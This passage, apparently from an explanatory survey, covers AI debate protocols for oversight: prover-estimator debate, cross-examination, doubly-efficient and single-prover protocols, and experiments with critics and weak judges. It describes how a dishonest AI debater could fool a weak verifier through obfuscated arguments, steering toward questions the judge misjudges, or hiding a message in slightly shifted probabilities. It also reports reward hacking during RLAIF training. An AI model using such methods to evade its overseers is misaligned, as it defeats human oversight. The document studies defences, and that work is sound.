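Honest provers can count on winning only if their arguments are *stable*, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims' probabilities can't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever every sub-claim's probability is within *ε* of its true value, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*.

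Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two-thirds of them did. Suppose 80 of 120 studies are favourable. If 20 of those 80 fail, only 60 remain, which is not a majority. An estimator that gives each favourable study a 1% chance of failing can give the majority at most a 4% chance of failing. It reaches this maximum by having a random 20 of the 80 fail together 4% of the time, so that each study fails 4% × 20/80 = 1% of the time. A 1% error in the sub-claims becomes a 4% error in the conclusion, so *ρ* is 4.

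A proof that needs all of its 100 steps is far less stable. The estimator can give each true step a probability of 99% while treating exactly one step as false. Each step's probability is off by only 1%, but the conclusion's probability is zero, so *ρ* is 100. The ten-step school-trip calculation has the same weakness, with a *ρ* of 10.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement where human judgement is imprecise, because an argument that needs many uncertain judgements to all be right deserves suspicion. That is reasonable for evidence about a drug, but many correct calculations and proofs depend on every step being right.

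### How the payoffs work

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. First, the protocol draws "yes" or "no" at random, using the estimator's initial probability, and pays the prover a small amount if the result matches its answer. In each round, it then draws true or false for every sub-claim, using the estimator's probabilities, and works out whether the current claim would follow. The prover receives

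weight × direction × (result − earlier probability).

The result is 1 if the claim follows and 0 if it doesn't. The direction is +1 if the prover called the earlier probability too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. At the end, the verifier's judgement replaces the random draw. The weight at each stage is *ρ* times the previous one. With a *ρ* of 4 and one round of splitting, the weights are 1/16 for the initial answer, 1/4 for the round and 1 for the verifier's judgement.

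Suppose the honest prover answers that most of the 120 studies favour the drug, and the estimator gives this a probability of only 20%. The prover calls that too low and lists the studies. The estimator now has two main options:

- It can give accurate probabilities for the studies. The majority then always holds, and the prover gains 1/4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.20.
- It can stay consistent with its 20%, which means that the majority has to fail in 80% of the draws. At least one favourable study must then have a probability of 80% or less. The prover picks that study and calls its probability too low. The verifier confirms the study's result, and the prover gains at least 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.20.

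The estimator also loses at least 0.20 if it compromises between the two. This works because the weights increase. The estimator can hide an error by spreading it over many sub-claims, each off by only a quarter as much, but the next weight is four times as large. It does best by giving the true answer a probability of 100% at the start, which leaves the prover with 1/16.

In general, an honest prover with a *ρ*-stable argument gets an average payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of rounds of splitting. This bound holds however much computing power the estimator has, but it requires the prover to know the right answer to every sub-claim that might come up.

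A dishonest prover gains nothing on average from an obfuscated argument, even if the estimator never finds the false sub-claim. Suppose exactly one of the argument's 100 sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. An honest estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0% and each sub-claim 99%, and holds that exactly one sub-claim is false. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in the round. If it picks a sub-claim and calls 99% too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 debates out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages to zero.

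The soundness theorem extends this to every strategy a prover might use. For each one, some estimator keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

(probability that its answer is right) / *ρ*^(*d* + 1) + *η*,

where *η* is a margin that can be as small as desired. This estimator uses more computing power than the prover, but by a limited factor. The proof starts from arbitrary probabilities and corrects them whenever the prover could tell them apart from the truth. After a limited number of corrections, the prover can no longer profit from the errors that remain. Nobody could run this procedure in practice, because each correction requires the right answers. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, not that training will find it.

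The soundness theorem doesn't require stability, so an estimator can defeat a false argument, stable or unstable. But it can also defeat a true argument that is unstable. In the 100-step proof, with the payoffs set for a *ρ* of 4, an estimator that denies the true conclusion and claims that exactly one step is false loses only 0.01, much less than the 0.0625 (1/16) guaranteed to a prover with a stable argument. Setting *ρ* to 100 would restore the guarantee but reduce it to 0.0001.

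Small guarantees make training difficult. With a *ρ* of 4 and five rounds, an honest prover is guaranteed only 1/4,096, and *η* has to be even smaller for honesty to be rewarded visibly more than lying. The bound on the estimator's size grows with 1/*η*² and with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims per round. The second factor is 64 for two sub-claims and over a billion for ten, so a long argument needs many rounds with few sub-claims in each.

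The guarantee for training is also an average over questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a prover that settles on the best strategy it can find, given that the estimator will respond as well as possible. With a *ρ* of 4 and five rounds, right answers are guaranteed more than 95% of the time only if stability fails on no more than about one question in 410,000. The same limit applies to the prover's knowledge of the sub-claims. Even then, the verifier can't always tell from a single debate which side is right.

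### Evidence that fails independently

The 2025 version required a stronger kind of stability, in which errors shrink between the sub-claims and the main claim. If the estimator gives each sub-claim a probability of 90%, it should give the main claim 95%. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that enough independent evidence makes this possible. The proof follows John von Neumann's method of building reliable circuits from unreliable parts by majority vote. As with votes among verifiers, the majority helps only if the pieces of evidence don't all fail together.

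This result doesn't carry over to the corrected definition, which limits the error in each sub-claim but lets the errors occur together. An estimator can always assign a 10% chance to all the evidence being false at once, and the conclusion then fails 10% of the time. So *ρ* can't be less than 1 if the conclusion depends on the evidence at all. More evidence still helps if more of it has to be false before the conclusion fails. If all 120 drug studies were favourable, *ρ* would be 2 instead of 4.

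Independence still matters when a majority vote replaces the original question. A debate might establish that most studies found the drug effective, but the drug may still not work if the studies share a flaw. The verifier can't rule this out by checking the studies one at a time. Independence concerns whether the studies would go wrong together, which depends on facts such as who supplied the data and which methods the researchers shared. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that no set of questions to the judge about individual pieces of evidence can establish independence.

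The 2025 theorem also requires the judge's mistakes about different pieces of evidence to be independent. This is unlikely if one weak model judges all the evidence, since it tends to repeat its errors on similar questions. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence could accurately say whether they are independent.

### Objections and replies

Beth Barnes, who had described the problem in 2020, praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for debate. A protocol can always stay sound by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the hard part was accepting honest arguments that look the same, and noted that the protocol excludes any proof that needs all its steps. Irving agreed and hoped for more experiments with people and new sets of test questions.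 Jacob Pfau, another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, thought the result was more significant for anyone who had not realised that obfuscation need threaten only completeness.

Barnes sees two possible solutions. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because honest debaters can usually find a more stable argument. Or a new protocol might detect whether the debaters would know where to look if there were a flaw. For instance, mathematicians would quickly recognise a false step in the proof that a primality test works, but they can't tell which range of numbers contains a factor.

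A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two have similar knowledge and computing power, as two copies of the same model would. If the prover is stronger, it may find arguments that the estimator can't defend against. Only the verifier can be weak in this protocol, so a small model that is safe to trust can't simply take the estimator's place.

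Charlie Steiner raised the case of a verifier with a systematic bias, such as one that always finds negative-sounding claims improbable. The prover writes and picks the sub-claims, so it can steer the debate towards ones that the verifier will misjudge. Irving conceded that such errors can defeat the approach even if the debate itself works as intended, and suggested that other protocols might resist some of them.

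The payoffs make this a serious weakness. In the example with weights of 1/16, 1/4 and 1, if the estimator correctly gives a false sub-claim a probability of 0% and the verifier accepts it, the prover gains 1, 16 times what an honest prover can count on. The estimator could predict the verifier's mistake and give the sub-claim a high probability, but that might contradict its low probability for the main claim, and the prover could exploit the contradiction.

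### Tests with real models

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained models with ordinary debate on mathematics problems with known answers, using a language model as judge. When a single model was trained on the judge's rewards, its accuracy soon peaked and then fell while the rewards kept rising. Debate training reduced this divergence. In *debate with self play best of n optimization*, improving the model that proposed answers against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. If that held for prover-estimator debate, a fixed estimator might be enough in practice, but the theory relies on an estimator that adapts to the prover.

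In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran the first complete training test of prover-estimator debate. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They debated answers to multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long, and larger models judged the final sub-claims. The estimator trained in every iteration, but the prover only in every fifth, so that the estimator could adapt.

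Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear improvement either. In one debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, although it had access to the passage.

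Guan and Hou argue that scale alone does not explain the failure. They blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way training changes a model. Their test can't show whether they are right, because all the models were small and the debates were short. They also trained the estimator on the correct labels for sub-claims rather than on the protocol's payoffs. They do not regard the result as a refutation of prover-estimator debate.

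They did not build arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, and no published experiment appears to have used real models to test whether the protocol resists obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou recommend first training the estimator separately until its probabilities are accurate on new sub-claims, and trying long arguments with hidden flaws only once joint training is stable.

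## Cross-examination and the errors it can expose

Before Barnes and Christiano's physics debates ran into obfuscated arguments, they had a simpler problem with ambiguous terms. In a question about a floating iceberg with a large air bubble inside, the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and air together when defending one sub-claim, and the ice alone when defending another. Each sub-claim was true under the meaning used to defend it, but no single meaning made both true. The honest debater could see the trick but could not reliably explain it to the judge in the space the rules allowed.

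Cross-examination covers two practices. In *direct questioning*, as in Prover-Verifier Deliberation, the verifier asks the prover about a doubtful sub-claim. The prover sees the whole exchange, so it can pick whichever answer suits the point it is defending at that moment. In *isolated questioning*, which Barnes and Christiano proposed in 2020, the opponent questions a separate copy of the prover that has not seen the later argument.

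### How an isolated copy fixes a definition

Suppose a prover claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It gives two sub-claims, that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and that two lie between 5 and 10. The prover lists 2, 3 and 5 if the verifier queries the first sub-claim, and 5 and 7 if it queries the second. Each list is defensible, but together they count 5 twice. Once the debate has narrowed to one sub-claim, the verifier sees only one list and finds nothing wrong.

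Now the opponent questions a copy of the prover that has seen both sub-claims but doesn't know which one the opponent will dispute. The opponent first asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy answers "No", the opponent disputes the second sub-claim, because 7 is the only prime left in that range. If the copy answers "Yes", the opponent asks whether "between 0 and 5" also includes 5. A "No" leaves only 2 and 3 in the first range, so the first sub-claim is false. Another "Yes" means the argument counts 5 twice, and the opponent disputes the step from the sub-claims to the conclusion. If the prover later contradicts its copy, the opponent shows the verifier both answers.

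A developer can easily isolate a language model by running the same model again or, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, by removing the earlier messages of the debate from its context. Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and Christiano suggested two substitutes. The debaters can replay the debate from an earlier point whenever an answer surprises the opponent, or a teammate who left the room early can answer from the debater's notes.

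Isolated questioning also extends what debate can settle in theory. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, ordinary debate can settle every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Isolated questioning adds problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. If the copies answer consistently, the verifier can treat their answers as lines from a very long document and ask for any line, even though nobody has written the document out.

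Cross-examination will miss a mistake that every copy repeats, like the wrong answers on which all eight of Sonnet 4.6's samples agreed. Copies of an honest prover may also disagree by chance, especially about something obscure, so a single contradiction is weak evidence of dishonesty. Asking several copies the same question helps distinguish a shifting definition from an occasional slip. A prover might also try to avoid saying anything definite. Barnes and Christiano hoped this would fail because the opponent can show the verifier that the prover refused to commit to a claim, so the prover can't use that claim later.

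### A protocol for judgements that vary

Doubly-efficient debate uses isolated copies to reduce the verifier's work. "Doubly-efficient" means that the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the task would take, and the verifier needs far less. In the simplest version, the prover writes out every step of its work, and the opponent names one step as wrong. The verifier checks only that step and the earlier results it uses, so the amount of checking hardly increases with the total number of steps.

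This version requires each step to have a definite right answer, but judgements often vary between people, or between runs of a model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions say to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and reasonable judges may disagree about whether a particular study has one. For such cases, the protocol works as follows:

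1. At each step, the prover states the probability that a randomly chosen judge would answer yes. It might state that 75% of judges would call a certain study flawed.
2. The two sides generate a random number between 0 and 1. The prover gets one number from an isolated copy of the opponent, and the opponent gets one from an isolated copy of the prover. They add the two and drop any whole number from the sum.
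3. If the result is no higher than the stated probability, the debate continues as if a judge had answered yes. Otherwise, it continues as if a judge had answered no.
4. The opponent can stop the debate at any step and dispute the stated probability.
5. If the opponent stops, the verifier collects many judgements on that one question. The opponent wins if the share of yes answers is too far from the stated probability, and the prover wins if it is close.
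6. If the opponent never stops, the result of the last step is the verdict.

If the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, they add up to 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43. That is below 0.75, so the review leaves the study out. If the prover made the draw alone, it could state an accurate 75% for every doubtful study and still leave out exactly the ones that contradict its conclusion. With a shared number, as long as one side picks at random, the other can't influence the result.

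An honest opponent estimates each probability itself and stops the debate if the prover's figure is clearly wrong. An honest prover loses little if the debate is stopped, because the judges' answers will almost always confirm its figure. A dishonest prover can still misstate its figures by amounts too small to dispute, and these errors could add up over a long argument. The protocol therefore works only for arguments in which small errors have a limited effect on the verdict.

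People would answer the disputed question during training, but not once the model is in use. Users then rely on the model's answer unless the opponent objects, and the opponent has to recognise a wrong step without a verifier to settle the dispute.

### How many samples a disputed step needs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the effect of small errors by requiring the argument to be *K-Lipschitz*. This means that if each judgement's probability changes by at most some small amount, the final verdict's probability changes by less than *K* times that amount.

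Their example is a survey of 100 people who answer yes or no, each with a 1% chance of giving the wrong answer. These errors move the expected share of yes answers by at most one percentage point. But if the survey is used to determine whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, a single wrong answer flips the result, and the result is wrong 43% of the time. *K* is about 1 for the share and about 100 for odd or even. It is also about 100 for an argument that needs 100 nearly certain judgements all to be right, so the condition excludes much the same arguments as stability does in prover-estimator debate.

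The larger *K* is, the more precisely the verifier has to measure the disputed probability. If errors may change the final probability by at most five percentage points, each stated probability has to be right to within 5/*K* points. Estimating a probability near one half to within *x*, with 95% confidence, takes about 0.96/*x*² samples, so the number of samples needed grows in proportion to *K*².

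The published protocol is much stricter. It sets *d* = 150*K* and takes 192*d*² × ln 100 samples, or about 20 million × *K*².

| *K* | Error allowed in each probability | Samples for that precision | Samples in the published protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 384 | 20 million |
| 2 | 2.5 points | 1,537 | 80 million |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 38,416 | 2 billion |
| 100 | 0.05 points | 3.8 million | 200 billion |

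With the published numbers, debate saves judgements only if the full argument would need more than 20 million of them. Better constants could make it useful for much shorter arguments, but the number of samples would still grow with *K*². The theorem is attractive because, for a fixed *K*, this number doesn't depend on the length of the argument.

The protocol accepts a true claim with probability at least 60% and a false one with probability at most 40%. To improve these guarantees to about 95% and 5%, a developer would have to run roughly 65 debates and take the majority verdict. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict the judges' answers very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge may overestimate the debaters' ability.

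### Reading only a few bits

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate the verifier has to read when every step has a definite answer. They describe a calculation as a network of simple logical operations, each with two inputs. The prover writes down the result of every operation, and the opponent gives the location of a result it considers wrong. The verifier reads the location, the result there and the operation's two inputs.

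For a calculation with *s* operations, this takes log₂ *s* + 3 bits. With about a million operations, the location takes 20 bits and the three values take one bit each, for a total of 23. No protocol can do much better. If the result depends on all *n* bits of the input, the verifier has to read at least log₂ *n* bits, and choosing what to read at random can save only about three bits.

These 23 bits contain only one judgement, on whether a single operation follows from its inputs. The rest give that operation's location, which a weak model could misread. If it misread each bit of the location 1% of the time, it would check the wrong operation in 18% of debates, and in those debates a prover that had lied about only one operation would usually win. A program can follow the location without this risk.

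The result is less useful for judgements that vary, because it assumes a verifier that makes no mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the number of bits stays so small when the debaters have limited power or the verifier must consult human judgement. They also call for tests with real language models.

### Doing without an opponent

By using a single prover, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, avoid debate's assumption that one of two equally capable models argues for the truth. In one of their protocols, the prover and verifier take these steps:

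1. The prover does the whole calculation and lists every question that required outside judgement, along with the answers. It sends the verifier a short code computed from the list. Finding another list with the same code is practically impossible, so the prover can no longer change its answers.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the claimed result follows from the list behind the code.
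3. The verifier picks entries at random, and the prover reveals them with evidence that they belong to the list.
4. The verifier puts these questions to the judge and accepts the result if every answer matches.

The code serves the same purpose as the isolated copy, because the prover must commit to its answers before it is told which ones the verifier will check.

Random checks are likely to catch a lie only if the prover has to falsify many answers. Chen and colleagues call a calculation *ε-robust* if its result stays the same whenever at most a share *ε* of the answers change. The verifier then checks 2/*ε* answers at random. If more than a share *ε* are false, the probability that every check misses them is at most (1 − *ε*)^(2/*ε*), which is less than 14%. When *ε* is 1%, the verifier makes 200 checks, whether the list has 10,000 answers or a million. With 300 checks, this probability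 falls below 5%.

Suppose 40 out of 120 studies find that a drug works, and the prover claims that a majority do. It has to misreport at least 21 studies, or 17.5% of them, so 12 random checks would miss every misreported study only about 10% of the time. But if 60 studies were favourable, misreporting just one more would produce a majority, and the verifier would have to check nearly every study to be confident of finding it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover protocol can work for every calculation that relies on outside answers, because some results depend on every one of those answers. They suggest making judgements more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people.

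Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that needs only one outside answer, but the answers have to follow a simple algebraic formula (a low-degree polynomial). Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few points, much as two different straight lines cross at most once, so comparing them at one random point would almost certainly expose a false list. That point usually doesn't correspond to any real question, so a person or a language model can't supply a value there, though a suitably encoded database can. Chen and colleagues see this protocol as a first step towards covering judges whose answers a simple model could learn.

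Random errors by the judge are a problem even for robust calculations. If the judge disagreed with a correct entry 1% of the time, all 200 answers would match in only 13% of reviews, and the verifier would reject most honest provers. A practical version would have to allow some mismatches and use more checks to distinguish the judge's random errors from a prover's dishonesty. Chen and colleagues leave experiments and tasks that nobody can describe as a calculation to future work.

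### Errors that more samples leave in place

Repeated sampling can't correct a judge that gets a question wrong in nearly every run. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open how debate could cope with a judge that is wrong on some set of questions. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the original debate proposal, took up the problem in a 2025 post for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Irving assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share *ε* of questions, but nobody knows which ones. It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring that share. A developer might use the questions people ordinarily ask, but trained debaters could concentrate on a strange type of question that rarely comes up otherwise and that the judge nearly always gets wrong.

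For example, suppose a judge gets 1% of ordinary questions wrong. If a dishonest prover can build its argument in 200 ways, each ending in a different question, the judge will get about two of those questions wrong on average, even if they are no harder than ordinary ones. After training, most debates might end on questions the judge gets wrong, even though its error rate on ordinary questions is still 1%.

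A dishonest opponent can exploit the same weakness in doubly-efficient debate. The opponent chooses where to stop, so it can search a correct argument for a single step that the judge will get wrong. If the judge is wrong on 1% of steps, independently, 87% of 200-step arguments contain at least one such step. Systematic errors can therefore cause false rejections as well as false acceptances.

One way to deal with the judge's errors is to make the argument robust, so that it reaches the right conclusion through different questions even if the judge answers some of them incorrectly. Irving thinks this is a lot to ask, because whoever designs the argument would have to work around errors without knowing where they are.

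He therefore proposes a change to the rules. The prover argues that a statement is true, and the opponent tries to refute it. The opponent also chooses a rule that marks at most a share *ε* of all questions as unreliable, and it can replace the judge's answers to those questions with any others. If both sides have unlimited computing power, the prover can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any such set of questions. Since the judge's real errors are one possible set, they can't make a false claim win.

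This guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The developer knows the distribution of questions used to measure the share *ε*.
- The judge's real errors stay within that share.
- True claims have arguments that can survive the loss of any such set of questions.

The last assumption is hard to meet. In the school-trip calculation, the opponent could mark the question "Is 120 × 7 equal to 840?" and answer it falsely. The honest prover would then lose unless it could establish the entrance cost another way.

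A commenter raised a stronger version of this objection, using the example of whether a particular computer program ever stops. The questions relevant to one program are a tiny share of the questions about all possible programs, so the opponent could mark all the relevant ones and leave the prover with nothing to argue from. The commenter noted that this only works if the opponent knows the topic before it chooses the rule. The opponent does know the topic first in the version of the protocol that Irving describes next.

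That version deals with a practical problem. A rule that covers every possible question is far too large to write down, but if the opponent decided during the debate, it might mark whichever answers turned out to be inconvenient. Irving's solution is a form of isolated questioning. The protocol saves a copy of the opponent after the debaters receive the main question. Whenever a question for the judge comes up, the saved copy, reset each time, decides whether to mark it. The verifier also gives the copy a random sample of questions to confirm that it doesn't mark too many.

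The copy must work out a good strategy before the debate begins, which could be very hard. Irving considered building the rule as the debate proceeds, but did not know how, because different branches of an argument can lead to the same question. He was also unsure how much of the guarantee would remain for debaters with limited computing power, who could only take account of sets of errors they can describe efficiently.

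It is also unclear how to choose *ε*. Measuring a judge's error rate requires the right answers, and nobody may have those for the hardest questions. One reply to the post suggested comparing the judge with a larger team that has more expertise and time. Another option was to raise *ε* until the system could no longer do useful work and then lower it slightly. That would give the most protection possible while keeping the system useful, but it might still be less than the judge's real errors require.

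Chen and colleagues' protocol doesn't solve this problem, although it also tolerates a share *ε* of wrong answers. Their *ε* is the largest share of answers in one calculation that the prover can falsify without changing the result, and the protocol treats the judge's own answers as correct. If the prover and the judge make the same mistake, their answers will match and the check will miss it.

### What truthful arguments can convey

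Debate can also influence the verifier even when the verdict is right and every statement is accurate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the prover can show this with many pieces of evidence. If the prover also wants the verifier to blame poor maintenance, it can pick evidence that suggests that cause. The verdict will be correct, but the verifier may also form a belief about the cause that was never tested in the debate.

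A simple search problem shows how much one correct answer can reveal. A program must find any marked item in a long list, where one half has three times as many marked items as the other, but which half is hidden. If the program searches at random, it will return an item from the fuller half 75% of the time, so someone who had no idea which half was fuller would be 75% sure after seeing one answer. If the program deliberately searches one half more often, it can send a message of its own through its choice of answer while still answering correctly every time.

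Holland and colleagues prove a related result for the doubly-efficient protocol with varying judgements. The prover knows a hidden yes-or-no fact and shifts all its stated probabilities slightly up or down, depending on the fact. If the shift is smaller than 1/(16*d*), an honest opponent almost never has grounds to stop the debate, and the prover's chance of winning changes by little more than one percentage point. But the shifts affect the random results of the steps, so someone reading a long record of those results can work out the hidden fact.

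The information revealed grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift, until the record reveals the whole fact. With the published constants and a *K* of 1, the largest safe shift is about 0.04 percentage points. Revealing most of the fact would take on the order of six million uncertain judgements, for the same reason that it takes millions of tosses to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 50.04% of the time. Shading probabilities is therefore a very slow way to send a message in this protocol. Choosing which evidence to present, as in the bridge and search examples, can reveal much more in a single step.

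To counter the shading, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over a window of recent steps as well as the error in a single step. Honest errors tend to cancel out over many steps, leaving a constant shift visible in the average. A window of *W* steps can detect shifts as small as 1/(*d*√*W*), so 256 steps are enough to detect a shift of 1/(16*d*). A prover that shifts its probabilities by at least that much then wins with probability at most 1/150, while an honest prover with a true claim still wins with probability at least 60%. The drawback is that the verifier has to sample judgements for every step in the window.

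The guarantee covers only shifts that stay in one direction. A prover that alternated between small upward and downward shifts in a prearranged pattern would keep the average shift near zero, and anyone who knew the pattern could still read the message. The check also doesn't test which evidence the prover chooses to present, so the prover in the bridge debate could give accurate probabilities and still present only the evidence that points to poor maintenance.

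## When an independent critic helps a weak verifier

One way to counter a prover's selective evidence is to have a second strong model, a *critic*, examine the same answer and report any errors to the verifier. In early experiments, how much the critic helped depended largely on how much the verifier could see for itself.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo defended opposite answers and could show the judge verified quotations. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time with debate, 54% with a single consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and 48% with no help. Human judges scored 88%, 78% and 60% under the same conditions.

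The comparison with consultancy somewhat overstates debate's advantage. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so it couldn't score more than 60% when half the consultants defended a wrong answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) later trained models to win debates and, according to the talk, used a better-calibrated judge. Training the debaters made judges more accurate, but training consultants to persuade did not.

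Kenton and colleagues then tested debate on nine sets of questions, including six where the judge could see everything. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. On those six sets, however, it helped little or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 judged better with debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 did not improve significantly, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without it. When the answer was in an article the judge couldn't see, debate did help, but showing the judge the article helped more. Much of the gain that Khan and colleagues measured may therefore have come from the quotations rather than the contest between the debaters.

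When Kenton and colleagues let the stronger model choose its side, judges noticed that it had chosen a wrong answer far more often in debate than in consultancy. Debate also made judges somewhat less likely to agree with the model when it chose a right answer, because an opponent always argued the other side.

### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removes that obligation to disagree. In its version of debate, the prover writes an answer and a critic, which is a copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge labels the answer right or wrong. In consultancy, the prover defends its answer alone. In both setups, the judge sees the full problem and the answer.

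The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from examples and applies it to a grid of coloured cells. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and a grid counts as correct if every cell matches the solution. The last column shows the gain in *macro-F1* from using debate instead of consultancy, with its 95% interval.

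| Prover and critic | Judge | Test | Prover solves | Judge solves | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 74% | 65% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 68% | 59% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
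| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65% | 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Like balanced accuracy, macro-F1 gives a low score to a judge that approves everything. Let *a* be the number of right answers accepted, *w* the number of wrong answers rejected, and *e* the total number of the judge's errors. The F1 score is 2*a*/(2*a* + *e*) for right answers and 2*w*/(2*w* + *e*) for wrong ones, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The next table applies these formulas to 1,000 answers from Qwen3.5-122B, of which about 737 are right, using the error rates Elasky and colleagues report for the 35B judge.

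| | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Right rejected | Wrong rejected | F1, right | F1, wrong | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 737 | 263 | 0 | 0 | 84.9 | 0 | 42.4 |
| Consultancy | 702 | 160 | 35 | 103 | 87.8 | 51.4 | 69.6 |
| Debate | 703 | 87 | 34 | 176 | 92.1 | 74.4 | 83.2 |

The share of correct verdicts rose from 80.5% to 87.9%, while macro-F1 rose about twice as many points. Nearly all the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. Macro-F1 gives each wrong answer more weight because there are fewer of them than correct answers.

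### Which errors the critic removed

The next table gives errors as percentages of all answers. "Alone" means that the judge saw the answer without any speeches.

| Prover and judge | Wrong accepted: alone | Consultancy | Debate | Right rejected: alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 17.0 | 16.0 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 13.3 | 18.3 | 8.3 | 10.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
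| Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 16.0 | 27.7 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 13.0 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 11.3 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 13.8 | 10.3 | 7.5 |

In the three pairs that benefited, wrong acceptances were 7 to 10 points lower after debate than after consultancy. The drop is much larger as a share of wrong answers alone. The Qwen3.5-35B judge went from accepting about 61% of wrong answers after consultancy to 33% after debate, and Opus 4.5 went from about 70% to 47%.

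For the Opus pair, the benefit of debate depends heavily on the baseline. The prover's speeches made Opus 4.5 accept more wrong answers, and the critic undid most of that effect. Opus 4.5 still accepted slightly more wrong answers after a debate than when it saw only the answer. Compared with judging alone, debate helped it accept more right answers, which it had often rejected because it couldn't solve the puzzles itself.

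### A critic that knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions are both met. The critic must be better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. The next table compares critics and judges by macro-F1, calculated from the study's error rates.

| Prover and judge | Critic | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
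|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 86 | 66 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 90 | about 73 | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 74 | 62 | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 73 | 79 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 74 | 73 | −0.2 |

How much better a model is at checking answers than at finding them doesn't show whether it will help a judge. All five critics were better at checking, including gpt-oss-120B, which solved 68% of the problems but judged about 80% of its own answers correctly. Its judge, gpt-oss-20B, judged 83% of the same answers correctly without help, so the critic had nothing to add. The advantage compares a model only with itself, but a critic is useful only if it can correctly judge some answers that the judge gets wrong. The advantage is also easy to have, since a critic that agreed with every answer would already be right as often as the prover.

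The size of the advantage may still matter, since it was 16 to 28 percentage points in the three pairs that benefited and 11 to 12 in the other two. These results show only that an advantage is not always enough.

Critics themselves endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of all cases. They objected to a right answer in less than 2% of cases on the puzzles, but in 3% to 11% on the programs. One critic skipped the line that updates a count while tracing a correct program, and got an output of −1 instead of the correct 3. When the prover pointed to the skipped line, the critic repeated the same trace. False objections may be more common for programs because a judge that can't run the code has trouble spotting a bad trace.

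### A judge that checks the criticism

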